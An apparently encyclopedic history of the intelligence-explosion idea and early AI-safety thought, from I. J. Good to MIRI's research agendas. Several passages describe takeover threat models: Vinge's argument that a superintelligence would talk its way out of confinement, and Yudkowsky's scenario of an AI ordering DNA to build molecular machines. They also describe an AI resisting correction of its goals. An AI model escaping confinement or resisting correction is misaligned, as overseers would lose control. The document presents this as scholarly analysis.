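# How belief in an intelligence explosion shaped the early AI-safety community

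## The argument for an intelligence explosion and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once machines can design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Between roughly 1996 and 2016, a small group of writers and researchers, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came to think that such an explosion was a serious possibility and could end human life. The first organisations for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, formed around that concern.

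Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but the threshold is blurry. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a machine at least as good as a person at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so the first "human-level" machine might look very superhuman. Superintelligence is a higher bar. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper from the 1990s, Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from dealing with other people to making original discoveries in science.

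In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI, and the improved AI makes the next improvement. This process could lead to an intelligence explosion, but it could also peter out. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Someone can expect AI to help build superintelligence and still expect a slow takeoff.

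### Good's argument, step by step

Good spent much of the Second World War at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, as chief statistician to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, relates that the two men talked there about intelligent machines. Twenty years later Good put his argument into a single paragraph:

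1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

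There is little to dispute in the argument before the word "unquestionably". A machine that outdid people at chess and poetry but not at engineering would not count as ultraintelligent. If human engineers managed to build an ultraintelligent machine, a better engineer should be able to build a better one.

An explosion also requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by enough, and soon enough, for the gains to build up. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, machines could keep designing better successors forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. Good's paragraph doesn't rule this out. Barrat calls the paragraph a "simple and elegant proof", which is too generous, because Good asserts the most important step without proving it.

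Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an earlier version of the argument, in which machines learn how they are built and then design larger and more economical ones. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but gave no reason. In a footnote he wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, though he preferred other explanations for the limits of human brains. An editor of the volume added a bracketed note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.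 Critics still make this objection, that research gets harder as it goes on.

Good argued that the machine was worth building. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had told British television viewers in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. His limited support for that figure comes from the 1962 essay. Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and our ancestors were human for only about a million of those years. Good inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more,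 and matching a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that. This is a reasonable argument about where the difficulty lies, but it covers only the distance from ordinary to brilliant minds and leaves open what happens beyond them.

Good also answered a worry from science fiction, that a machine might refuse to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He wrote that such a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. He cited an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

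Good did not give docility the same treatment. The condition seems odd because people are to learn from the machine how to control it, so they need a cooperative machine before they know how to keep it cooperative. Good did not say what would make it cooperative in the first place.

The famous paragraph takes up a few lines of a monograph more than fifty pages long, and most of the rest concerns the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that thinking is the activity of "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that fire together. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active for a while after the main assembly stops firing, and used them to explain how people recall things and how the meaning of a statement might exist physically in the brain. He argued that people remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording because the gist takes up less room. He used these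 ideas to design a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement much as a child does. In 1962 he had guessed that ultraintelligence would come in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that it was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity", which Good never used, into discussion of the future. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live. This trend seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could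 not go on in its familiar form.

Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, credit von Neumann with using the term for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid. Ulam's wording supports a weaker claim. He was summarising a conversation rather than quoting von Neumann, and the sentence does not mention thinking machines. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) also described his first draft of the obituary as "written in haste" to meet a deadline.

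The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, arrived at a singularity in the strict sense: a quantity that goes to infinity at a definite date. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked how fast research would move once machines could do computer science about as well as people. Let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial together, and let it start at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

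dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Money buys researchers, at a price that depends on how cheap computing is, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, so that a community of constant size 1 would double *x* every four years, the pace he took as normal. A community twice as large would do it in two. The two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

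Because the growth rate of *c* rises with the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive *R*. Solomonoff expected that in about forty years, hardware equal to the whole human community of computer scientists would cost 100 million dollars. Spending 10 million dollars a year (*R* = 0.1) from then on would bring the infinity point in about 11 years. At 100 million dollars a year it would take 4.6 years, and at 1 million it would take 21.5.

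He did not believe growth would become infinite, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He instead predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The critical assumption was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

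Solomonoff thus supplied a mechanism for the explosion, which Good had only asserted. It differs from the one Good had in mind, because Solomonoff's artificial scientists need not be cleverer than human ones, only cheap and numerous. He added as an afterthought that one large machine equivalent to many scientists would out-think that many separate scientists, because its parts would communicate better. Machines that improved themselves were still out of reach in 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not got his program Eurisko to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

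The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge connected these ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He quoted both Ulam and Good, and wrote that von Neumann seemed to have had "normal progress" in mind when he spoke of a singularity. Vinge used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which he expected to speed up progress, including progress in creating still greater intelligence. He saw four routes to it: computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

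Vinge disagreed with Good about whether an ultraintelligent machine would be docile. He wrote that it would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that confinement would fail because a person locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly could talk their way out over some years of their own time. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour whoever left them out. Nor could governments simply forbid the research, since someone else would then gain the economic and military advantage of each advance. He called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening, as superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as specialised components.

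These are analogies, as Vinge admitted of his picture of what would follow the singularity. The locked house assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, but thinking speed alone doesn't establish that a machine would have that goal. Vinge was more careful about how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain's computing power. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and the intelligence explosion would never start.

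Good seems to have ended up close to Vinge's view of how an intelligence explosion would end. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it Good, writing in the third person, returned to the opening sentence of his 1965 paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings. The evidence for this change is Barrat's report of one document, in which Good said only that he suspected it. The passage doesn't revise his view that an explosion would come.

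### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s, people were using "singularity" for three different claims. One was Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and intelligence grows uncontrollably.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil saw the singularity as the culmination of steady acceleration. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next, so overall progress grows exponentially. Burden and colleagues report that he used this law to predict 20,000 years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century and a singularity in 2045.

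In its remaining use, "singularity" means the point past which forecasts stop working, whatever the machines do after that. Vinge described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in things they could not imagine.

Vinge's paper contains all of these claims, which helps explain why people in later disputes talked past one another. Evidence against one claim need not count against the others. If computer chips stopped improving on schedule, that would be evidence against Kurzweil's curve but not against Good's inference, which includes no date. Technology could also speed up for a century without an intelligence explosion, if people did all the design. Anyone who holds that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable has reason to doubt detailed forecasts of it, whether of paradise or extinction.

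Vinge's phrase about computers that are "awake" caused further confusion by inviting arguments over machine consciousness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set that question aside, writing that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world to suit its preferences. They pointed to chess programs, which pursue a goal without being conscious. Yudkowsky also kept to the narrow sense of the idea. He opened a long paper on the subject with Good's paragraph and treated the explosion as a question about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses the intelligence it has to improve itself.

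## Yudkowsky's view that the first self-improving AI decides the future

Yudkowsky took the idea of a singularity from Vinge. He described how in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 message to the mailing list of the Extropians, who were transhumanists, people who think that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and come to a sentence about a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

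Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in a message headed *Sites* (1996) to the list. The essay opens with a calculation that assumes computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AI systems running on those computers then take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite. The calculation is similar to Solomonoff's infinity point but simpler, and it leaves out everything that faster thinking would not speed up, such as building a chip factory. Yudkowsky drew from it the practical rule of getting to the singularity as fast as possible, which he called the "Interim Meaning of Life".

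He also had a philosophical argument for hurrying, which he reconstructed and took apart in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome has the same value, *c*. The expected value of any action is then

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × *c*

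Yudkowsky argued that if life has no meaning, every action has the same value, so that possibility can't affect the choice between actions, and people may act as if life has a meaning. He took millennia of disagreement about what that meaning is as a sign that the question is too hard for people, and concluded that they should build a superintelligence to answer it. On this view, anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was claiming either that extinction was the right outcome or that there was no right outcome, in which case there was no reason to hold back.

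The cancellation is valid, but the argument then wrongly assumes that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had thought of "should" as a force that would bind any mind able to work it out, and had assumed that whatever bound such a mind would be what people mean by "right". He had also feared that nanotechnology weapons would arrive before superintelligence, which made every delay look dangerous.

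Yudkowsky's plans grew more concrete over the next few years. *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a set of guesses about life after the singularity, drew on his long technical proposal, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he set out the technologies and money needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to do it. In July 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence. He later added a note to the plan saying that much of it was obsolete, including the idea of starting an AI industry and the open-source method of development.

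### From speed to safety

Yudkowsky changed his mind in two stages, about two years apart. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that he had made a huge philosophical blunder about morality at sixteen. He had thought that creating a friendly AI required only starting a powerful self-improving process and leaving it to run. By his account, he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty, around the time the institute began.

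The first result of that admission was *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length work. "Friendly AI" meant a system that acts to benefit people and not to harm them, however far it advances beyond human level. The term described behaviour and did not imply that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky ruled out safeguards that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because they would fail once the AI improved. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain an AI by force. A perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers had been wrong about what that was.

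Even then, Yudkowsky treated friendliness as a precaution. He thought it made sense to choose a design known to be safe over one whose safety was unknown. He did not yet believe that a superintelligence could fill the universe with something as pointless as paperclips.

The second change came in late 2002. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky credited it to a science-fiction story he never finished. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a certain outcome, along with whatever earlier events led up to it. The effect had no mind, but like human planning and natural selection, it confined the future to a narrow region of what was possible. He generalized from these three cases to the idea of an optimization process, which is anything that narrows the future in this way.

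Until then he had pictured a goal as something a mind could reflect on and outgrow. An optimizer, as he now used the term, needs only a model that links actions to outcomes and a utility function, which is a rule that scores those outcomes. The same optimizer with a different function would steer toward a different future, and nothing in it would correct a bad function. Looking back at his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out the human species and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

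He described what followed in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had known that he could die, but had believed the singularity itself could not go wrong. Now he saw that a person could follow every rule of good science, lead the best project in the field, and still cause a catastrophe. He decided to stop and say that he did not know how to build a safe AI. He thought this greatly lowered his status, because AGI researchers gave credit for writing code, or at least for being ready to write some.

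Yudkowsky continued to believe in an intelligence explosion, but he changed his mind about whether intelligence brings good goals with it. In 1997 he saw the explosion as a reason to hurry, because superintelligence would settle every other question, but after 2002 he saw it as a reason to stop, because a mistake in the first self-improving AI would be permanent.

Messages and plans from the 1990s independently confirm that Yudkowsky once wanted speed above all. The date and cause of the second change rest on his own memory, and he warned that he was unsure of the order of events and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A commenter on his essay asked how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argued similarly that Yudkowsky had made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident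 prediction at each stage of his career. That is a good reason not to take his estimates on trust, but his post-2002 argument has to be judged by its steps.

### The mature argument

Yudkowsky (2006) gave the argument its best-known form in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book on global catastrophic risks that Oxford University Press published in 2008. When the draft was ready, he asked readers to replace any links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to the chapter.

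Yudkowsky began with the physical differences between software and brains. A programmer can copy an AI, run it on more hardware and edit its code, but can't do any of this to a person. The AI could also do these things to itself. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, roughly half a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky thought physics allowed a brain a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds.

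An AI that can edit itself may also get better at editing itself. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and *k* is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If *k* is 0.9994, a single splitting leads to a total of about 1,700 before the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, as it was in Chicago, the reaction keeps growing until someone stops it, and Fermi's doubled every two minutes. The physicists had added material layer by layer for weeks, with no dramatic effect until *k* passed 1. A self-improving AI might likewise seem unimpressive for years and then cross a threshold at which each improvement leads, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size.

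The analogy shows that smooth progress in the inputs can produce a sudden change in the output, but it gives no reason to think that *k* for AI research is above 1, or that it would stay there as the easy improvements ran out. Fermi measured *k* as the pile grew and could predict where it would reach 1, but nobody had a comparable measurement for AI. Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, in posts that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

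Yudkowsky thought an AI would pass through the human range quickly because the range is narrow. People notice the gap between a village idiot and Einstein because they spend their lives comparing humans with each other. He wrote that the gap is a small dot on a scale that starts at the amoeba. An AI climbing that scale would look stupid for a long time, then overtake the most able people soon after matching the least able. This argument assumes that the same scale suits machines. Humans share a brain design, and an AI with a different design could be far better than us at some tasks and far worse at others for many years. It would then have no single moment of passing the human level.

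Yudkowsky then had to explain why a program with no body or money would be powerful. He answered that people underrate intelligence because the word makes them think of professors rather than of what separates humans from mice. People who say intelligence is no match for a gun, he argued, forget that intelligence made the gun. Humans had no great advantage in teeth or claws, and an observer of early humans would have seen no sign that they would one day build tanks. He imagined an AI that works out how to design proteins, emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA to order, and pays or persuades someone to mix what arrives, creating the first molecular machines. If this took days or weeks, a rival project a few months behind would have no time to respond, and the first AI to reach the threshold would determine what happened to everyone.

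How dangerous this would be depends on whether intelligent minds tend to be benevolent, and much of the chapter criticizes the habit of assuming that they do. Yudkowsky described a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly said that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. But when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described him as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group did the same, less strongly, with stories about a superintelligent computer called "Uncomp". So people can sincerely believe that an AI is unlike a human and still imagine it as one.

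People who accept that an AI may not start with human preferences may still assume that it would choose to adopt them. Yudkowsky's example was the pulp-magazine cover on which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Told that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that advanced aliens could engineer themselves to like soft skin. But an alien that likes hard shells has no motive to make that change. Similarly, an AI might be able to rewrite its goals to match ours but have no reason to. Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a huge map with humans in one tiny circle, and wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

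The experiment is evidence about people and doesn't show what an AI would be like. The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers don't pick designs at random from the space of possible minds. They choose designs that are useful to people and may train them on human writing, which could make the resulting AIs similar to human minds or only make them seem similar. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that a designer can't rely on an AI having human values by default. In 2004 he wrote that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a goal best satisfied by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

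He also told a story, possibly apocryphal, of army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did perfectly on photographs held back for testing, then failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky feared a similar failure on a larger scale, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and its surroundings are familiar, but behaves differently once it is powerful and its surroundings are new.

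Yudkowsky thought that programmers could not fix a self-improving AI the way they fix bugs in ordinary software, because a system that maximises a fixed utility function will resist changes to that function. Suppose the function rewards paperclips and the programmers propose to replace it with one that rewards human welfare. The AI judges the proposal by its current function, and because the replacement would lead to fewer paperclips, it acts to prevent the change. The programmers must therefore get the goals right, or at least make the AI accept correction, before it becomes strong enough to stop them.

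The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. In 2010, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the institute's position, so he had to construct one himself. His version contained several "probablys", which compound. If six steps each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before, all six hold only 26 per cent of the time. A 26 per cent chance of extinction would be ample reason to act, but it is far below the near-certainty with which Yudkowsky often wrote.

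### Deciding what the first AI should want

If the first self-improving AI will hold all the power, somebody must decide how it should use that power. In 2004, Yudkowsky divided this problem into three parts. The AI needed a goal that stayed the same while it rewrote itself, which he called "relatively straightforward" in theory. It also needed something nice to do, which he considered harder. He considered the hardest part to be designing a framework in which the stated goal did what its programmers thought it did and did not wipe out the human species.

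Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's answer to what the AI should do. He introduced it with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B.

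Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agreed. He gave names to the ways in which this could go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when a person's future wishes depend on chance events.
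- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Someone who would not want a banana if he had one, and would complain if he didn't, has a muddled volition about bananas.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now.

The AI would weigh wishes by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish held by a tenth of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to cause it. For example, if our distant, wiser selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that would be a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

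The scheme was meant to avoid giving the programmers power over everybody else. Yudkowsky objected to lists of commandments for AIs because they left no way out if whoever wrote them was wrong. He asked what people in earlier centuries would have fixed in place forever, and which of our own practices later generations would regard as crimes. His scheme was only a starting point, since the AI could be replaced or removed if humanity's extrapolated wishes favored that.

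Yudkowsky acknowledged that the proposal was missing its central part. The AI takes a detailed model of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition, but he did not say how to compute the complicated part. He also didn't know whether the wishes of different people would converge. He wrote that the essay had become obsolete within two days and that he might scrap the idea in 2005. He warned that arguing about what a Friendly AI should want was easy, enjoyable and a distraction from the technical work. That question follows from the belief that a single AI will decide the future. If many systems of similar strength arrived over several decades, nobody would need one goal that all of humanity could endorse, and people could settle their differences through law, trade and politics as they do now.

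### An agent that can trust its successor

The institute's technical research started from the engineering standard in Yudkowsky's chapter. No general method can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, but engineers can build a chip that multiplies correctly because they choose a design they understand. Yudkowsky wanted to be able to describe an AI's goals with the same confidence, even after a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them.

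This is one reason the institute worked on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In Newcomb's problem, you can take just a closed box, or also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the action with the best effects. Because the contents are already fixed, it takes both boxes, and nearly always leaves with a thousand dollars. If it could edit its own code before the prediction, it would make itself take only the closed box. An AI programmed with causal decision theory would therefore not keep it, and its programmers would have to know what the AI would turn into.

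In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of the computation it is running. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has in effect run the same computation, so the agent takes one box and gets the million. To apply this rule, an agent must reason about what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different output, and nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how to do that.

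The goal that survives rewriting, which Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward in 2004, turned out to contain a serious obstacle. Consider an agent, A1, that reasons in a formal system *T*, meaning a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. A1 takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action achieves its goal. It is considering whether to build a cleverer successor, A2, which has the same goal, uses the same system and follows the same rule. A1 reasons as follows:

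1. A2 will take an action only if it has found a proof in *T* that the action achieves the goal.
2. So for any action that A2 takes, *T* proves that the action achieves the goal.
3. Whatever *T* proves is true.
4. So A2's actions will achieve the goal, and it is safe to build A2.

A1 can't take the third step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if *T* proves the statement "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true", then *T* already proves φ. Write Prov(φ) for "*T* proves φ". The proof goes like this:

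1. Assume that *T* proves Prov(φ) → φ.
2. By a method that goes back to Kurt Gödel, construct a sentence ψ that refers to itself, so that *T* proves ψ to be equivalent to Prov(ψ) → φ.
3. Reason inside *T*. If ψ has a proof, then so does Prov(ψ) → φ. A proof of ψ can also be checked, so Prov(ψ) has a proof as well. Putting the two together gives a proof of φ. So *T* proves Prov(ψ) → Prov(φ).
4. With the assumption, *T* therefore proves Prov(ψ) → φ.
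5. That is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ.
6. Since ψ has a proof, *T* proves Prov(ψ), and by step 4 it proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If *T* could prove that its own proofs are always reliable, it could prove that if 0 = 1 has a proof in *T*, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove 0 = 1, so only an inconsistent system can prove that all its own proofs are reliable.

A1 can still approve a particular action of A2's by finding the proof itself. But A1 builds A2 to find actions that A1 can't. If you knew where a better chess player would move, you could play as well as he does. An agent that has to check each of its successor's decisions in advance gains nothing from the successor's greater intelligence.

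A1 could instead use a stronger system, consisting of *T* plus the axiom that whatever *T* proves is true. It could then trust an A2 that used plain *T*. But A2 would have to use a still weaker system for its own successor, and so on. To have ten generations of successors, an agent would have to start ten levels above *T*. Each generation would be able to prove less than its parent, whereas recursive self-improvement is supposed to make each generation more capable.

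Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They called an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of agents much like itself, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. They showed technical ways around the obstacle. One, from their colleague Benja Fallenstein, replaces the fixed number of levels with an unspecified number, which each agent treats as one lower for its successor. This lets all the agents use the same system. Their results covered agents in simple, predictable worlds. Any real agent must deal in probabilities, and for such agents they offered only what they called a very crude extension and left the main question open.

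An agent can also trust its successors too much. An agent whose goal is for someone to press a button at some point might build a successor, prove that the successor will get the button pressed, and so leave the button alone. If every successor reasons the same way about its own successor, nobody ever presses the button. Researchers at the institute called this the procrastination paradox. A satisfactory theory had to let an agent trust its successor enough to build it, but not so much that it could put off its goal forever.

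Real AI systems don't demand proofs before they act, so the obstacle may not apply to them. People trust colleagues, and laboratories train new models, without the kind of guarantee that Löb's theorem forbids. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used proof because it was the clearest available model of justified confidence, and they did not predict that the first superintelligence would be a theorem prover. If even a simplified agent could not coherently trust a copy of itself, then something was missing from the theory of rational agents. The obstacle is therefore a real discovery about formal reasoning, but much weaker evidence of a danger in machines that reason in other ways.

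### The research agenda and what it left out

In late 2014 Fallenstein and Nate Soares, a research fellow who became executive director the following year, collected these problems in a technical research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. By then the institute had changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the term "alignment", meaning making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, was replacing "Friendly AI". The largest part of the agenda, on highly reliable agents, covered how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should make choices, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other parts covered agents that would let people correct them despite errors in their goals, and ways for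 an AI to learn human values.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for starting with theory. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly if it had unlimited computing power. No machine beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon's work had made clear what such a machine had to approximate. They thought alignment was still where chess had been in Poe's time, because nobody could write a program for a safe superintelligence even for an infinitely fast computer.

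The agenda had little to do with machine learning as most researchers practised it. Yudkowsky had compared the early hope that a trained neural network would turn out intelligent to alchemy, because the people who held it could not explain why training should produce intelligence. He feared that someone would build an AI by piling up algorithms that worked, without understanding the whole, and would then believe it was friendly without understanding why it should be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he listed that approach among the ways to destroy humanity, and wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendly AI. He was right that an AI might be built without being understood, since today's leading systems are very large neural networks whose designers can't fully explain what they have learned. He was much less successful in planning for it, because MIRI's mathematics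 described agents with explicit goals and legible reasoning, which trained networks lack.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, objected to the strategy in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay in 2008. He thought that anyone trying to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He added that Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, because it was one small team among many and had set itself a harder problem while allowing itself fewer methods. On the group's own theory, only the first to finish would matter. Yudkowsky replied that friendliness could not be added to a finished AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that reaching AGI sooner was worthless unless one knew that the outcome would be good.

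Yudkowsky and Nesov had a good answer to anyone who proposed to build AGI first and make it safe later, but not to Legg's point about influence. If a less careful group was going to reach AGI first, a theory of friendliness would help only if that group adopted it and it fit the kind of AI they were building.

The institute could instead have tried to slow everyone down, but for years it did not. The contents list of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a technology) with minus signs and "selective support" with a plus. One of Yudkowsky's reasons, according to Alex_Altair's summary of the work, was that faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force but not to build a friendly one, which takes understanding. On that view, careful developers needed a head start, and a delay could help careless ones more if computers kept improving in the meantime.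 Another reason was that a Friendly AI would help people deal with every later danger. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought that a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce.

These choices made sense given the belief behind them. If a small project could set off an intelligence explosion with a few insights and ordinary computers, inspectors would have nothing to look for, and a small group with the right theory might save everyone. This reasoning is weaker if progress depends on enormous data centres and specialised chips, which governments can count.

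MIRI did adjust its research. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which assumed that powerful AI might resemble the systems of the time. *Logical Induction*, published that year by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. An agent using the method comes to trust its own future beliefs in a way that Löb's theorem permits, but the method is far too slow to be practical. In 2017 MIRI began further lines of research and kept most of the details private.

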